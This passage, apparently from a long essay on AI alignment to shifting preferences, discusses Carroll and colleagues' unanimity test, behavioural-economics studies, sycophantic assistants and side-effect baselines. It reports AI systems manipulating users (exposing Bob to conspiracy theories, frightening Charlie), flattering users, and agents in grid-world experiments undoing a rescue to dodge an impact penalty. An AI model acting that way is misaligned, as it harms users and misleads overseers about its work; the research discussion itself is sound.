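In the main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to normal at the next step if the system does nothing. Natural Bob gives each step of inaction 10 points and each exposure −100, while influenced Bob gives inaction −100 and exposure 100. Each would keep the same scores whether or not Bob was a conspiracy theorist at that step. Over three steps, their totals are as follows.

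| What the system does | Natural Bob's total | Influenced Bob's total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | −300 |
| Shows him the material once | −80 | −100 |
| Shows it twice | −190 | 100 |
| Shows it every time | −300 | 300 |

Each exposure takes 110 points from natural Bob's total, so he vetoes every policy that includes one, and only inaction passes. A system that added up satisfaction step by step would expose him every time, because losing 100 points at the first step and gaining 100 at each of the next two gives a total of 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone.

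Influenced Bob gains 600 points if the system always shows him the material, but this doesn't affect the verdict. A gain of 600,000 wouldn't either, so neither Bob can get his way by exaggerating. Influenced Bob's misery under inaction doesn't count against inaction, because the test uses doing nothing as the baseline for comparison. That choice of baseline needs its own defence.

The agreement rule also protects Bob. If he already believes the theories, though, he currently wants more of them, so his protection depends on a better-informed Bob refusing them. Under unambiguous desirability, natural Bob can block the material even if he isn't well informed, because he only has to be someone Bob could become again.

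### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would leave her energized. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges, but when she is energized, she wants them even for times when she will be tired and resent them. Carroll and colleagues give her the same payoffs as Bob, with tired Diana in the place of natural Bob, so the trainer is not allowed to nudge her.

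Most people will like this result less than Bob's. Many would consider energized Diana the better guide to what Diana wants, and influenced Bob the worse guide to what Bob wants. But the scores don't distinguish the two cases, so no formula that uses only the scores can protect Bob and also let the trainer nudge Diana. Someone would have to add the information that exercise improves people's judgment of their own lives and conspiracy theories damage it. The agreement rule is meant to supply that information through the idealized wish. It still wouldn't let the trainer nudge tired Diana, because her present refusal is a veto. Once she is energized, it would let the trainer nudge her again if she would also want this on reflection, whereas unambiguous desirability would still require tired Diana's approval.

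The outcomes for Bob, Diana and the paper's other worked examples look like this.

| Person | What the system could do | Which self objects | What passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | Show him conspiracy theories | Bob before exposure | Only inaction |
| Diana | Nudge her to exercise | Diana when tired | Only inaction |
| Derek | Spur him on to become a poet | Derek once he is one | Only inaction |
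| A news reader | Serve clickbait | The reader once disillusioned | Only the default, ordinary news |
| Charlie | Frighten him into drinking more water | None, for a modest increase | A modest increase |
| Taylor | Push Taylor towards one of two careers | None | Either career |

In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to write poetry, even though it wouldn't make him happy and he would hate the life. An assistant that served this ambition would keep him at a job he had come to loathe. The test prevents this, but it also means Derek never gets help with what he most wants to do.

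The example of Charlie shows that an action can pass without being attractive. He drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one short of his target. By making him anxious about dehydration, the AI can raise his target to three, so that he drinks two. Every reachable version of Charlie prefers this to inaction. But Charlie originally rated his situation −1, and the anxious Charlie who drinks two units rates his −5. The action passes because anxious Charlie would be even more upset about drinking one unit, and the test doesn't compare his rating with the original Charlie's. Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess, which seems too generous because the system helps people by frightening them.

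Only the default passes in four of these six cases, but this isn't an estimate of how often paralysis would happen. The examples were built to show that each way of handling changing preferences can fail, not to represent ordinary requests. Bob's system would presumably also answer questions about train times, and no reachable Bob need object to that.

### Does the test collapse into triviality?

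Kanwal and Tran expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction too often. They reason that inaction leaves the person's preferences unchanged and therefore always satisfies ParetoUD. They conclude that "robustness alone collapses alignment into triviality" unless designers add some account of which preference changes are good.

Inaction always satisfies unambiguous desirability, but it can fail ParetoUD. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and the AI can persuade Taylor to do either. Stuck Taylor likes both careers equally, the future cook prefers cooking, and the future teacher prefers teaching, but all three think staying stuck is the worst outcome. Both careers are therefore better than inaction according to all three versions of Taylor, so the second condition rules inaction out. Inaction passes the first condition because it is the standard of comparison,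 not because it keeps preferences fixed, since people also change when an AI leaves them alone.

The practical worry remains after these corrections, and the test makes it worse by giving every reachable self a veto, whether or not the AI would ever produce that self. As AI systems become more persuasive, they can turn people into a wider range of selves, so more selves must approve each action. Suppose an assistant could convince Alice of anything, including that medication reminders are an insult. The Alice who believes this could block reminders for the real Alice, even though the assistant never intended to persuade her. If the assistant were persuasive enough, some reachable Alice would object to almost anything, and even harmless help would fail the test.

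The agreement rule avoids this problem if it compares only two preferences, but a similar problem arises if the designer keeps adding idealized judges.

Carroll and colleagues anticipated the objection that the test is too conservative. They answer that if a system can do nothing that is unambiguously good, this may be a reason to reconsider "whether the system should be built at all". This seems right for Bob's system. If all it can do is turn people into conspiracy theorists, it is useful to learn that the test permits none of its actions, and we would not learn this from a weaker test that permitted some of them.

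The answer is less convincing for Diana's trainer. People buy a trainer because they expect to resist it, so a conflict between their present and idealized selves is part of what they are paying for. The paper mentions educational assistants and therapy chatbots as systems whose main value may lie in changing people. A patient with an anxiety disorder may well object to therapy that they are grateful for once they recover. If we took every such conflict as a reason not to build, we would give up some of the most valuable systems along with the worst. An empty list shows that somebody has to judge which changes are good, and that judgment may still favor building the system.

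The paper doesn't present ParetoUD as a finished solution, and it says that probably no one would want to use it in practice. It compares eight objectives, and each of the other seven can leave one of a person's selves worse off than if the system had never existed. So a designer who rejects ParetoUD because it often forbids help has to accept an objective that sometimes permits harm.

### Large gains, small objections and ties

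A veto can block the best action even when several others pass. Suppose the assistant has three plans for Alice's dinners this week. The table shows each plan's score relative to doing nothing, first by her present wishes and then by her idealized ones.

| Plan | Present | Idealized | Total | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: takeaways every night | +10 | −1 | 9 | no |
| B: a vegetable box with recipes | +2 | +3 | 5 | yes |
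| C: meals from a healthier restaurant | +4 | +1 | 5 | yes |

Plan A has by far the largest total, but the rule bars it because of a one-point objection. One defence of the rule is that present and idealized scores may not share a scale. This is fair when the scores are vague, but harder to accept when the objection is clearly slight and the benefit clearly large, as when someone on reflection would mildly prefer a different brand of tea.

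The rule also doesn't determine whether the AI should choose B or C, because both plans beat the default but present Alice prefers C and idealized Alice prefers B. Carroll and colleagues leave such ties to an arbitrary choice, though they suggest that methods for dividing gains fairly among several people might do better. An arbitrary choice is harmless when the options are dinners, but in Taylor's case it means an AI picks someone's career at random and then persuades them to accept it.

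Different ways of breaking the tie give different answers. Adding the scores doesn't break it, because both plans total 5. If present Alice decides, C wins. If we compare how much the less satisfied self gains under each plan, B wins by 2 to 1. B also wins if we multiply the two selves' gains, by 6 to 4. Economists use multiplication in bargaining problems partly because it doesn't require a common scale. If we doubled all of idealized Alice's scores, both products would double and B would still win.

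The last method seems best for an assistant. Both plans have already passed the check against mistakes, so there is little reason to keep the final choice from the person who will eat the food. The assistant can show her B and C and ask which she prefers. Taylor's assistant could do the same with the two careers, although Taylor might well still be unable to decide.

### Packages

Some actions that fail the test alone can pass it together. Suppose present Alice scores a Friday burger at +5 and an appointment with a dietitian at −2, while idealized Alice scores the burger at −2 and the appointment at +5. Idealized Alice vetoes the burger, and present Alice vetoes the appointment. If the scores are additive, the package is worth +3 to each of them, so both prefer it to nothing.

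The calculation adds present Alice's scores together and idealized Alice's scores together, but never adds one set to the other. Packages therefore recover some of the actions the vetoes block without requiring a common scale. In the independent case at the start of this section, 56 of every 100 actions pass, 24 satisfy only present wishes, and 14 satisfy only idealized wishes. If the assistant could pair each of those 14 with one of the 24, and the gains in every pair outweighed the losses on both sets of scores, another 28 actions would pass, making 84 in all.

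Packages tend to fail the test once half of the exchange is done. Suppose Alice eats the burger on Friday, and on Tuesday she refuses to go to the dietitian. If the assistant applies the rule again on Tuesday, her refusal blocks the appointment. If she sees the dietitian first, her idealized self then has nothing more to gain and would still rather she skipped the burger, so applying the rule again blocks the reward she was promised. The assistant can complete the exchange only if it judges the plan as a whole and then sticks to it, even when one version of Alice has come to object. That means overriding a present wish because of an earlier one, much as an advance directive does. If the assistant lets her back out instead, she may learn that she can get burgers by agreeing to appointments and cancelling them.

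Packages also give power to whoever assembles them. Plan A fails alone, but suppose the assistant could deliver both the takeaways and the vegetable box. If the scores can still be added, A and B together come to (+12, +2) and pass. Idealized Alice would be better off with B alone, but she accepts the pair because it is better than getting neither. A company could likewise bundle a service its users would badly miss with something they would reject on reflection, such as the sale of their data, as many terms of service already do.

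One safeguard is to forbid a package if part of it would pass on its own. The assistant would then have to deliver the vegetable box and test the takeaways separately, and the takeaways would fail. The burger and the appointment could still be packaged together, since neither passes alone. But the safeguard would block some sensible packages, and a company could get around it by designing its service so that no part works separately.

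Carroll and colleagues' test automatically permits packages because it applies to whole policies rather than single actions. A policy can include steps that some self dislikes, as long as that self does at least as well overall as under inaction. This makes the test less strict than it first appears, but also allows the unwanted takeaways. B alone doesn't count as an improvement on A and B together, because present Alice would lose the takeaways.

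### The economists' version of the problem

Economists faced a similar difficulty when they tried to judge people's welfare from inconsistent choices. In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, a choice situation consists of a set of options and an "ancillary condition", a circumstance that may affect what someone chooses but shouldn't affect what is good for them. Examples include the time of the choice, the order in which the options appear, and which one is labeled the status quo. Their criterion ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any condition that counts.

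The ranking of x over y still stands if the person picks a third option, z, when it is available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the criterion never produces a cycle, such as x above y, y above z and z above x. They also prove that it never contradicts a person's choices, and that any criterion that ranks more pairs of options must sometimes do so.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion often gives no ranking, and they concede that it is "not universally discerning". In a 2016 restatement, Bernheim gives the example of someone who values an object at anywhere from $3 to $5, depending on how others present the choice. An economist can conclude that owning the object is worth at least $3 and no more than $5 to this person, but must accept the uncertainty within that range.

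An economist who reaches no verdict can report that the evidence is mixed, but an AI must either buy the object or not. Under a rule that requires agreement, it would buy at $2 but not at $6. At $4, where the evidence is mixed, it also wouldn't buy, just as if the evidence had shown that the price was too high. An incomplete ranking is therefore a bigger drawback in a rule for action than in a measure of welfare, because the AI takes the default in every case that the ranking leaves open.

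Some apparent conflicts disappear when we describe the options more carefully. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as part of the option rather than as an ancillary condition, so a burger when Alice is hungry and a burger when she is full are different options. She can want one and refuse the other without contradicting herself. Describing options this way would let more actions pass the agreement rule, since a thoughtful Alice may object to burgers in general but not to this one after a long walk. But if the description included every detail of the situation, no option would ever appear twice, and we could learn nothing from past choices about future ones.

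Agreement among all of someone's choices can also be misleading. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) cites earlier work in which people consider only some of the available options, and an analyst who used the criterion would get their preferences wrong. Someone who never scrolls to the second page of a menu never chooses the dishes listed there, so the criterion may rank the first page's dishes above a dish she would love. Requiring unanimity yields fewer verdicts but doesn't guarantee that they are right. The paper also notes that even a correct model of such a person's attention may leave some options unranked.

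Bernheim and Rangel warn that if we counted every conceivable choice situation, inconsistencies might make choice "essentially useless" as a guide. Their remedy is pruning, or leaving out situations that confuse or manipulate the person. Bernheim's later framework begins with this step but restricts it to misunderstandings. An analyst may disregard a choice like Fred's request for the empty box, but must accept someone's informed preference for apples over pears even if the analyst prefers pears. The remaining choices needn't all agree, because the criterion uses whatever they have in common.

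Pruning would make every test in this section less strict. If the designer with ten idealized judges could show that five of them relied on a factual error, the share of actions that pass would rise from 28% to 47%. If the trainer could disregard tired Diana, it could nudge her off the couch. But tired Diana knows what exercise is like and doesn't want it now. Her wish doesn't rest on a mistake, so it still counts under Bernheim's standard. Excluding it would require someone to decide that her energized self is a better judge of her life, a decision Carroll and colleagues designed their test to avoid.

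## How often present and considered wishes differ

The more often people's present wishes differ from what they would want on reflection, the more the agreement rule blocks. Nobody can observe an idealized wish, so researchers compare a choice made on the spot with something more considered, such as a choice made a week ahead, a choice revised after a second look, or a survey answer. Even when people give these more considered responses, they still lack some of the facts, time or self-knowledge that their idealized selves would have.

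Many of the experiments ask people to choose between two options, whereas the rule compares an action with the default, which is what would happen anyway. Someone who picks an apple this week and a chocolate bar the next has changed their mind about which is better, but may prefer either to no snack. If so, and the default is no snack, both snacks would pass the rule. How often people change their minds is therefore not a measure of how often the rule would stop an AI from acting, unless one of the options is the default.

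### Snacks chosen a week ahead

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The employees chose between fruit and junk food (chocolate bars, crisps or nuts) for delivery a week later. When the researchers came back, they claimed to have no record of the earlier choices and asked everyone again what they wanted.

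Of the 200 employees, 99 chose fruit in advance, but only about one in six employees took it on the spot. About 70 of the 99 switched to junk food, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit. Altogether, about 37% of the employees reversed their choice.

The researchers also varied hunger by visiting either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. There were 50 people in each group.

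| When choosing ahead | At delivery | Chose junk food ahead | Took junk food on the spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

The advance choice falls well short of an idealized wish, although it looks like the considered one. When choosing ahead for the same time of day, hungry people picked junk food about 20 percentage points more often than full people. What someone would want next week under ideal conditions shouldn't depend on whether they are hungry when they choose.

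Read and van Leeuwen don't think the employees switched because they had mispredicted their desires. People in the first and last rows were about equally hungry both times, so they could have predicted what they would want by noticing what they wanted already. The researchers compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. They explain the switch with a model in which people count any later benefit at only a fraction β of its value. Suppose β is 0.5, fruit gives 25 units of benefit at once and 200 later, and junk food gives 100 at once and 100 later. On the spot, junk food wins:

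**fruit: 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125; junk food: 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150.**

A week ahead, all the benefits are in the future, and fruit wins:

**fruit: 0.5 × (25 + 200) = 112.5; junk food: 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100.**

The person knows the same facts and has the same tastes in both cases, so an assistant couldn't resolve the conflict by telling them the calorie counts. It would have to decide how much weight to give the present moment. But the researchers deliberately chose tempting snacks, so we shouldn't expect 37% of choices to reverse when someone is booking a train.

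### Choices that people correct on a second look

In other cases, people do change their minds once they notice an inconsistency in their choices. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement. The students saw the same choice described in several ways. For example, one screen might show a gamble in two stages and another only the final odds. The researchers then showed students pairs of their answers side by side and asked whether it made sense for the answers to differ.

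The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46.0% of their conflicting pairs to make them consistent. They changed only 1.9% of the pairs that already agreed, so being asked to reconsider wasn't enough to change their answers. Over the two sessions, conflicts fell from 22.4% to 8.4% of the number possible.

This experiment comes closer than the snack study to measuring an idealized wish. The researchers tried to approximate the full deliberation and freedom from error that philosophers such as Railton and Smith describe, though they consider it implausible that they fully succeeded. The students were about 21, had no money at stake in their answers, and were planning for a retirement more than 40 years away.

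When students revised a choice, they called the original a mistake in 45.7% of cases, and in 38.4% they said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. When they kept both answers, they said in 56.8% of cases that the situations were different enough to justify it. Across all conflicts, that works out to roughly 21% that were mistakes students corrected, 18% that ended because a student's wants had changed, and 31% that were differences students stood by. Much of the rest was indifference. A conflict between someone's choices can be a mistake, a preference that is still forming or a settled view, and an AI that saw only the choices couldn't tell which.

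One kind of conflict did not decline, with a rate of 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Some students made one choice about a gamble after passing up a safe investment, and a different choice when they faced the same gamble without having had that option. Standard theory treats the rejected option as irrelevant, but these students may care about what they gave up.

Reconsidered choices weren't very stable either. Among students who faced the same sums of money in both sessions, initial choices matched 72.5% of the time and reconsidered choices 77.7%. An AI that assumed these students' reconsidered choices would stay the same from the first session to the second would have been wrong about more than a fifth of them.

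*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reports an experiment with real money. The researchers first asked 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, whether they wanted general principles to make choices for them. One was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C. About 85% accepted each of the six principles, and about 10% accepted deliberately silly opposites. The participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had selected because such choices often lead people to break the principles.

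When participants saw that they had broken a principle they accepted, they changed the choice 47% of the time, gave up the principle 13% of the time, and left the conflict unresolved 37% of the time. So even after reflection, people sometimes favour the impulse over the rule. Accepting a principle also didn't make people better at following it. Those who had accepted one broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

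More recent work weakens the case for calling all these violations mistakes. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the experiment and repeated part of it with 451 people. It found that people saw violations of only two of the six principles as mistakes. These were the principle about A, B and C, and the principle that an extra option shouldn't change which of the original two someone prefers. The paper suggests that people may not recognize violations of more complicated principles even when someone points them out. If so, a better explanation might lead to more corrections, but it's also possible, given the results, that people don't regret those choices.

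There is also little evidence. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) counts only a handful of experiments on this question since 2010, and describes both main approaches as involving some "education" or "preaching". Participants may change a choice because they see that it was wrong, or because an experimenter has just called it inconsistent. Benjamin and colleagues' comparison with consistent pairs doesn't fully rule out the second explanation, since only the conflicting pairs came with a message pointing out the conflict.

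### Feeds, and what people say they want from them

Online platforms usually learn what people want from what they click on, share or linger over. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this behavior with what people say they want. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown the user, and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. For each tweet, users said whether they wanted to see more like it.

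Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets very slightly higher than the latest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets, which were also angrier, 0.18 standard deviations lower than the latest political tweets. Earlier tests at Twitter had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so what held their attention and what they said they wanted differed mainly for political tweets.

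Suppose a platform treated the latest tweets as the default, engagement as the present wish, and the survey answers as a stand-in for the idealized wish. Going by these averages, the agreement rule would let the platform rerank the non-political tweets but not the political ones. The rule could not make this distinction if it treated the whole feed as one action.

However, a quick yes or no to a tweet is a poor stand-in for an idealized wish, and is arguably just another present wish. When Milli and colleagues reranked the tweets by these answers, the feed became less angry, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Someone who thought about it longer might want to hear more from their opponents, but the researchers suggest that favouring one's own side may be partly deliberate, so more reflection won't necessarily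 remove it. In another version, they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

A platform can sometimes avoid a conflict between present and considered wishes. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment with a feed that gave less prominence to extremely frequent posters and toxic posts, and more to constructive discussion. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants weekly. The feed reduced participants' exposure to toxic content, a change they might prefer on reflection, without reducing their measured enjoyment of the platform.

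What people say can also be a worse guide to their preferences than what they do. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, 50 people made 750 choices about which of two hypothetical emails they would rather have AI draft. They then ranked four features by importance. Urgency ranked first on average but didn't predict their choices, while the effort of writing the email did. A formula that weighted the features by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, and one based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%. Weighting every feature equally did slightly better than using people's rankings.

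The difference between 57.7% and 61.3% is only about 27 choices out of 750. People also ranked effort almost as high as urgency, so they weren't badly wrong about themselves. The study measured self-knowledge, not what participants would want after learning that effort drove their choices. But it gives an assistant's designer a reason not to treat users' answers to a settings question like "When would you like help?" as their idealized wishes.

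### Popular assistants and useful ones

People may also like an assistant for reasons other than the quality of its help. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 American adults briefly discuss a personal problem with three versions of an AI. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked, 54.6% said they would most like to continue talking to the affirming version. These participants were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

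In a separate study of 1,364 people, participants in the AI groups held 12 conversations over three weeks. Those who talked to the affirming AI ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who talked to the neutral one (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people.

The researchers didn't measure whether most people want an AI that they would reject on reflection. The 500 people who chose an AI were a different group from those who used one for three weeks, and nobody told them about the effect on satisfaction before they chose. Had they known, some might have switched, while others might have accepted a loss of 0.19 points in order to feel understood. The researchers leave it to future work to test whether warnings or prompts to reflect would change people's choices.

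Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, found a similar difference between what people like and what helps them. They asked 98 people to judge whether 40 factual claims were true, with optional advice in eight styles. Advice raised average accuracy from about 56% to 72%. A step-by-step explanation and a plain statement of the key fact were among the most effective styles, but both ranked in the middle for popularity. The most popular style, which surrounded the answer with loosely related background, produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy.

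In this study, the present wish is for a style of advice, and accuracy measures how well each style works. But accuracy isn't an idealized wish. Participants said they liked short, simple advice that let them finish quickly, which is reasonable when the question is where a television comedy is set. They might accept a slower explanation if the claim were about a medicine. The study was also exploratory and tested each style on only five claims, with no claim used for more than one style, so a style might have looked better or worse because of its claims.

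### Conflicts that facts would settle

Giving people more information can resolve a conflict between their present and considered wishes if the conflict comes from a factual mistake, like Fred's about the boxes, but not if it comes from their priorities. To tell which kind of conflict it is, researchers have to give people the facts and ask them again.

The investment and lottery experiments came closest to doing this. They showed people where their own choices conflicted, without giving them new facts about the world, and people then corrected nearly half of the conflicts. An assistant could do the same by telling Alice that she has asked for a cautious savings plan and a risky pension. The snack study suggests that information would help much less when the conflict is between pleasure now and health later.

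The online studies don't separate the two kinds of conflict. Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet only once, so we don't know whether users would have changed their answers after checking whether a political tweet was true. Sabouri and colleagues told participants after every claim whether they had judged it correctly, but five claims are probably too few for participants to notice reliably which styles helped them.

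On this evidence, conflict is common when an option is enjoyable now but has bad consequences later, and when people face unfamiliar decisions about risk. There are also signs of it when people choose political content or personal advice. It seems much rarer when people's choices are already consistent, since the students changed only 1.9% of such choices on a second look, and the Twitter users' overall ratings differed very little between the two feeds. Conflict is probably also rare for routine requests, such as correcting a spelling mistake or finding a train, but this is a guess because none of these studies took a representative sample of what people ask an assistant to do.

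Researchers who took such a sample would also need to record what was at stake, because 20 conflicts in 1,000 requests could include serious decisions such as selling the house and stopping a medicine. They could adapt the deliberative poll, a method from politics that surveys people before and after they read balanced information and discuss it with others. For an assistant, researchers would ask whether the user preferred an action to the default, supply the relevant facts, wait a day or a week, and ask again. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* cites research on deliberative polls as evidence that reflection gives people better-defined preferences. In its own studies, with 30 participants, reflective dialogue made an AI 9–12% more accurate at predicting people's judgments. But participants gave the tested judgments only after the dialogue, so we can't tell how many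 judgments it changed.

Even a good study of this kind would measure only what people want after a short time to reconsider, which is a limited version of the idealized wish. In the experiments that asked people to choose again, the longest wait was about four weeks. That may be long enough to learn whether Alice would regret a burger or an angry email, but it provides almost no evidence about what she would want after years of reflection. An AI that relied on a prediction of that later wish would have little data to check it against.

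## Whether doing nothing is a neutral default

When Alice's present and idealized wishes conflict, the agreement rule has her assistant do nothing. This usually satisfies one of the two wishes and frustrates the other, even though it can look like staying out of the dispute.

Suppose Alice wants to keep her streaming subscription, but on reflection would want to cancel it. If the subscription renews automatically, the default is that she keeps it. The AI can't cancel it because she presently wants to keep it, so she goes on paying. If the subscription expires unless somebody renews it, the default is that it ends. The AI can't renew it because her idealized preference is to cancel, so she loses the service. Alice's preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from the company's billing terms.

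The same happens with any two options, x and y, when P(x) > P(y) but I(y) > I(x). The result is whichever option is the default, even though the rule treats present and idealized preferences equally.

If Alice asks for a burger that she would refuse on reflection, the assistant does nothing and she gets no burger, as her idealized self wants. If she refuses to see a dietitian but would want to on reflection, the assistant again does nothing and she gets no appointment, as her present self wants. But if she has a standing order for a burger every Friday, the assistant may not cancel it while she still wants it, so the burger arrives. With the same preferences about the burger, she gets it only if she had already set up a repeat order.

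If most people's assistants followed the agreement rule, companies could exploit this by making every charge renew automatically. Even a slight wish to keep the service would block a customer's assistant from cancelling it. Alice could protect herself by telling the assistant to let everything lapse unless she says otherwise. But if she would reject that setting on reflection, the assistant needs another rule for choosing the default.

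### What counts as doing nothing

Before Alice buys an assistant, it is easy to say what its inaction would be. After she has relied on it for a year, there are several candidates. AI researchers ran into this problem when they tried to stop systems from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give a system this total reward at each step:

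**reward for the task − β × (distance of the world from a baseline state).**

The number β determines how much side effects count. The researchers compared three baselines in small simulated worlds made of grid squares.

One baseline is the state of the world when the system began. In the test, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry diner, and the system only has to reach a goal square. Nobody can restore eaten sushi, so the diner's meal moves the world away from its starting state. When the system was penalized for distance from that state, it took the sushi off the belt to prevent this under two of the three ways of measuring distance. A system with no penalty mostly left the diner's food alone.

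Another baseline is the world as it would be now if the system had never acted. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the system has no reason to interfere. But in a different test, the system earns a reward for lifting a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the system, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the system collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

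The remaining baseline is stepwise inaction, the world as it would be if the system had skipped only its latest action. It prevented both kinds of bad behaviour in these tests. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later found a flaw in it. In their example, a robot has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes it. Once the door is open, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door.

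For this reason the 2020 paper recommends inaction from the outset. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) instead adopts the stepwise version, because comparing with inaction from the outset can penalize the same action repeatedly. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider neither satisfactory. A robot should close the door behind it but shouldn't put the rescued vase back in danger, and neither baseline distinguishes between these two ways of undoing its own effects.

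Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A self-driving car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Lindner and colleagues point out that starting the comparison earlier doesn't help if a human handed over the controls while the car was already moving. Krakovna and colleagues add that on a winding road, a system using the stepwise baseline gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since doing nothing would have caused a crash that spilled it anyway.

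The coffee example shows that approval is easy to get under the agreement rule when the default is terrible. Suppose Alice's assistant has paid her electricity bill for a year. This month it could pay through a partner company that adds a $30 charge. If nobody pays, she owes a $40 late fee.

| Default | What happens to the bill | Verdict on the $30 charge |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Alice's finances stay as they were a year ago | Unclear, since prices and her income have changed |
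| Inaction from the outset | Alice, who never had an assistant, pays it herself for free | Fails |
| The assistant skips this payment | Nobody pays it, and she owes $40 | Passes |

Under the last default, both versions of Alice would rather lose $30 than $40, so the assistant is allowed to overcharge her. Using inaction from the outset as the default gives a better answer, but it requires guessing how Alice would have managed for a year without help, which gets harder as time passes. Naiff and Goel (*Low-impact agency*, 2023) also warn that a system trying to reverse changes it made long ago may do severe harm, because people have since made decisions based on them.

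A more promising baseline is an AI that always hands the decision to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes this idea, which comes from a blog post by Kosoy. In Alice's case, the baseline assistant would tell her the bill is due and leave it to her. She could then pay it without a fee, so the $30 charge would fail the comparison. This baseline works for bills and bookings, but is less useful in a car at 70 miles an hour, when a passenger may have no time to take the wheel.

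Carroll and colleagues' test of unambiguous desirability also uses inaction as its baseline, though they acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. They recommend extra caution about influencing people where defining it is especially hard. This is sensible advice, but if caution means doing less, designers still have to specify what doing less would be.

### Staying put as an assumption

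*Knightian Decision Theory* (Bewley, 1986) sets out an economic theory of choice that explicitly favours the status quo. It drops the usual assumption that a person can rank every pair of options and adds an inertia assumption, under which the person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo.

In Bewley's model, someone who is unsure of the odds considers a range of probabilities and prefers an option only if it does better under all of them. Suppose Alice thinks the chance that a share will rise is somewhere between 40% and 60%. A bet that wins $10 if it rises and loses $10 if it falls is worth between −$2 and +$2 on average, so she declines it. She would decline the opposite bet for the same reason. But if she had inherited either bet, she would keep it, because giving it up isn't better under every probability in her range.

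The agreement rule has the same structure, with two wishes in place of a range of probabilities. Bewley needed a separate assumption to get inertia, because being unable to rank two options is no reason to keep the current one. Likewise, when Alice's two wishes conflict over the subscription, neither is a reason to favour an option because it is the default, so the designer who adds that preference has to justify it.

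Inertia also gives odd results when chance is involved. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) imagines someone who wouldn't choose to give up two oranges for four apples, or two apples for four oranges. A coin flip between the two trades would gain them one apple and one orange on average, which they would like. Yet whichever way the coin lands, they get a trade they don't prefer to what they had.

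An assistant could face this with the burger and the dietitian. Suppose, as before, that present Alice scores them at +5 and −2, and idealized Alice scores them at −2 and +5. Each option fails the rule on its own. A coin flip between them is worth +1.5 on average to both versions of her, so it passes if the rule uses average scores. But once the coin lands, one version of Alice would prefer that the assistant do nothing. Lederman develops a theory that rejects such coin flips, but it violates a standard axiom about how people should rank gambles.

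### Evidence that people favour what they have

Alice's present wish may itself be biased towards the status quo. *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reports a series of experiments in which people stuck with the status quo disproportionately often. In one, described in *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), people imagined inheriting a large sum and chose among four investments. When they were told that much of the money was already in one of them, many more chose it, even though the cost of switching was insignificant.

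Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the same pattern in university staff's choices of health plans and retirement programmes. According to *Status quo bias*, an online reference entry, one health plan with clearly better premiums and deductibles had a growing share of new employees but a much smaller share of those who had enrolled earlier. Changing tastes can't easily explain this difference.

Researchers asked two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other, to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Bostrom and Ord report that 60.2% of the customers with reliable service chose what they already had, and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among the customers with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

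Some of this may be reasonable. Households with frequent power cuts may have bought generators, for example. Bostrom and Ord accept that each study's results could have other explanations, but they think later experiments have ruled out many of them.

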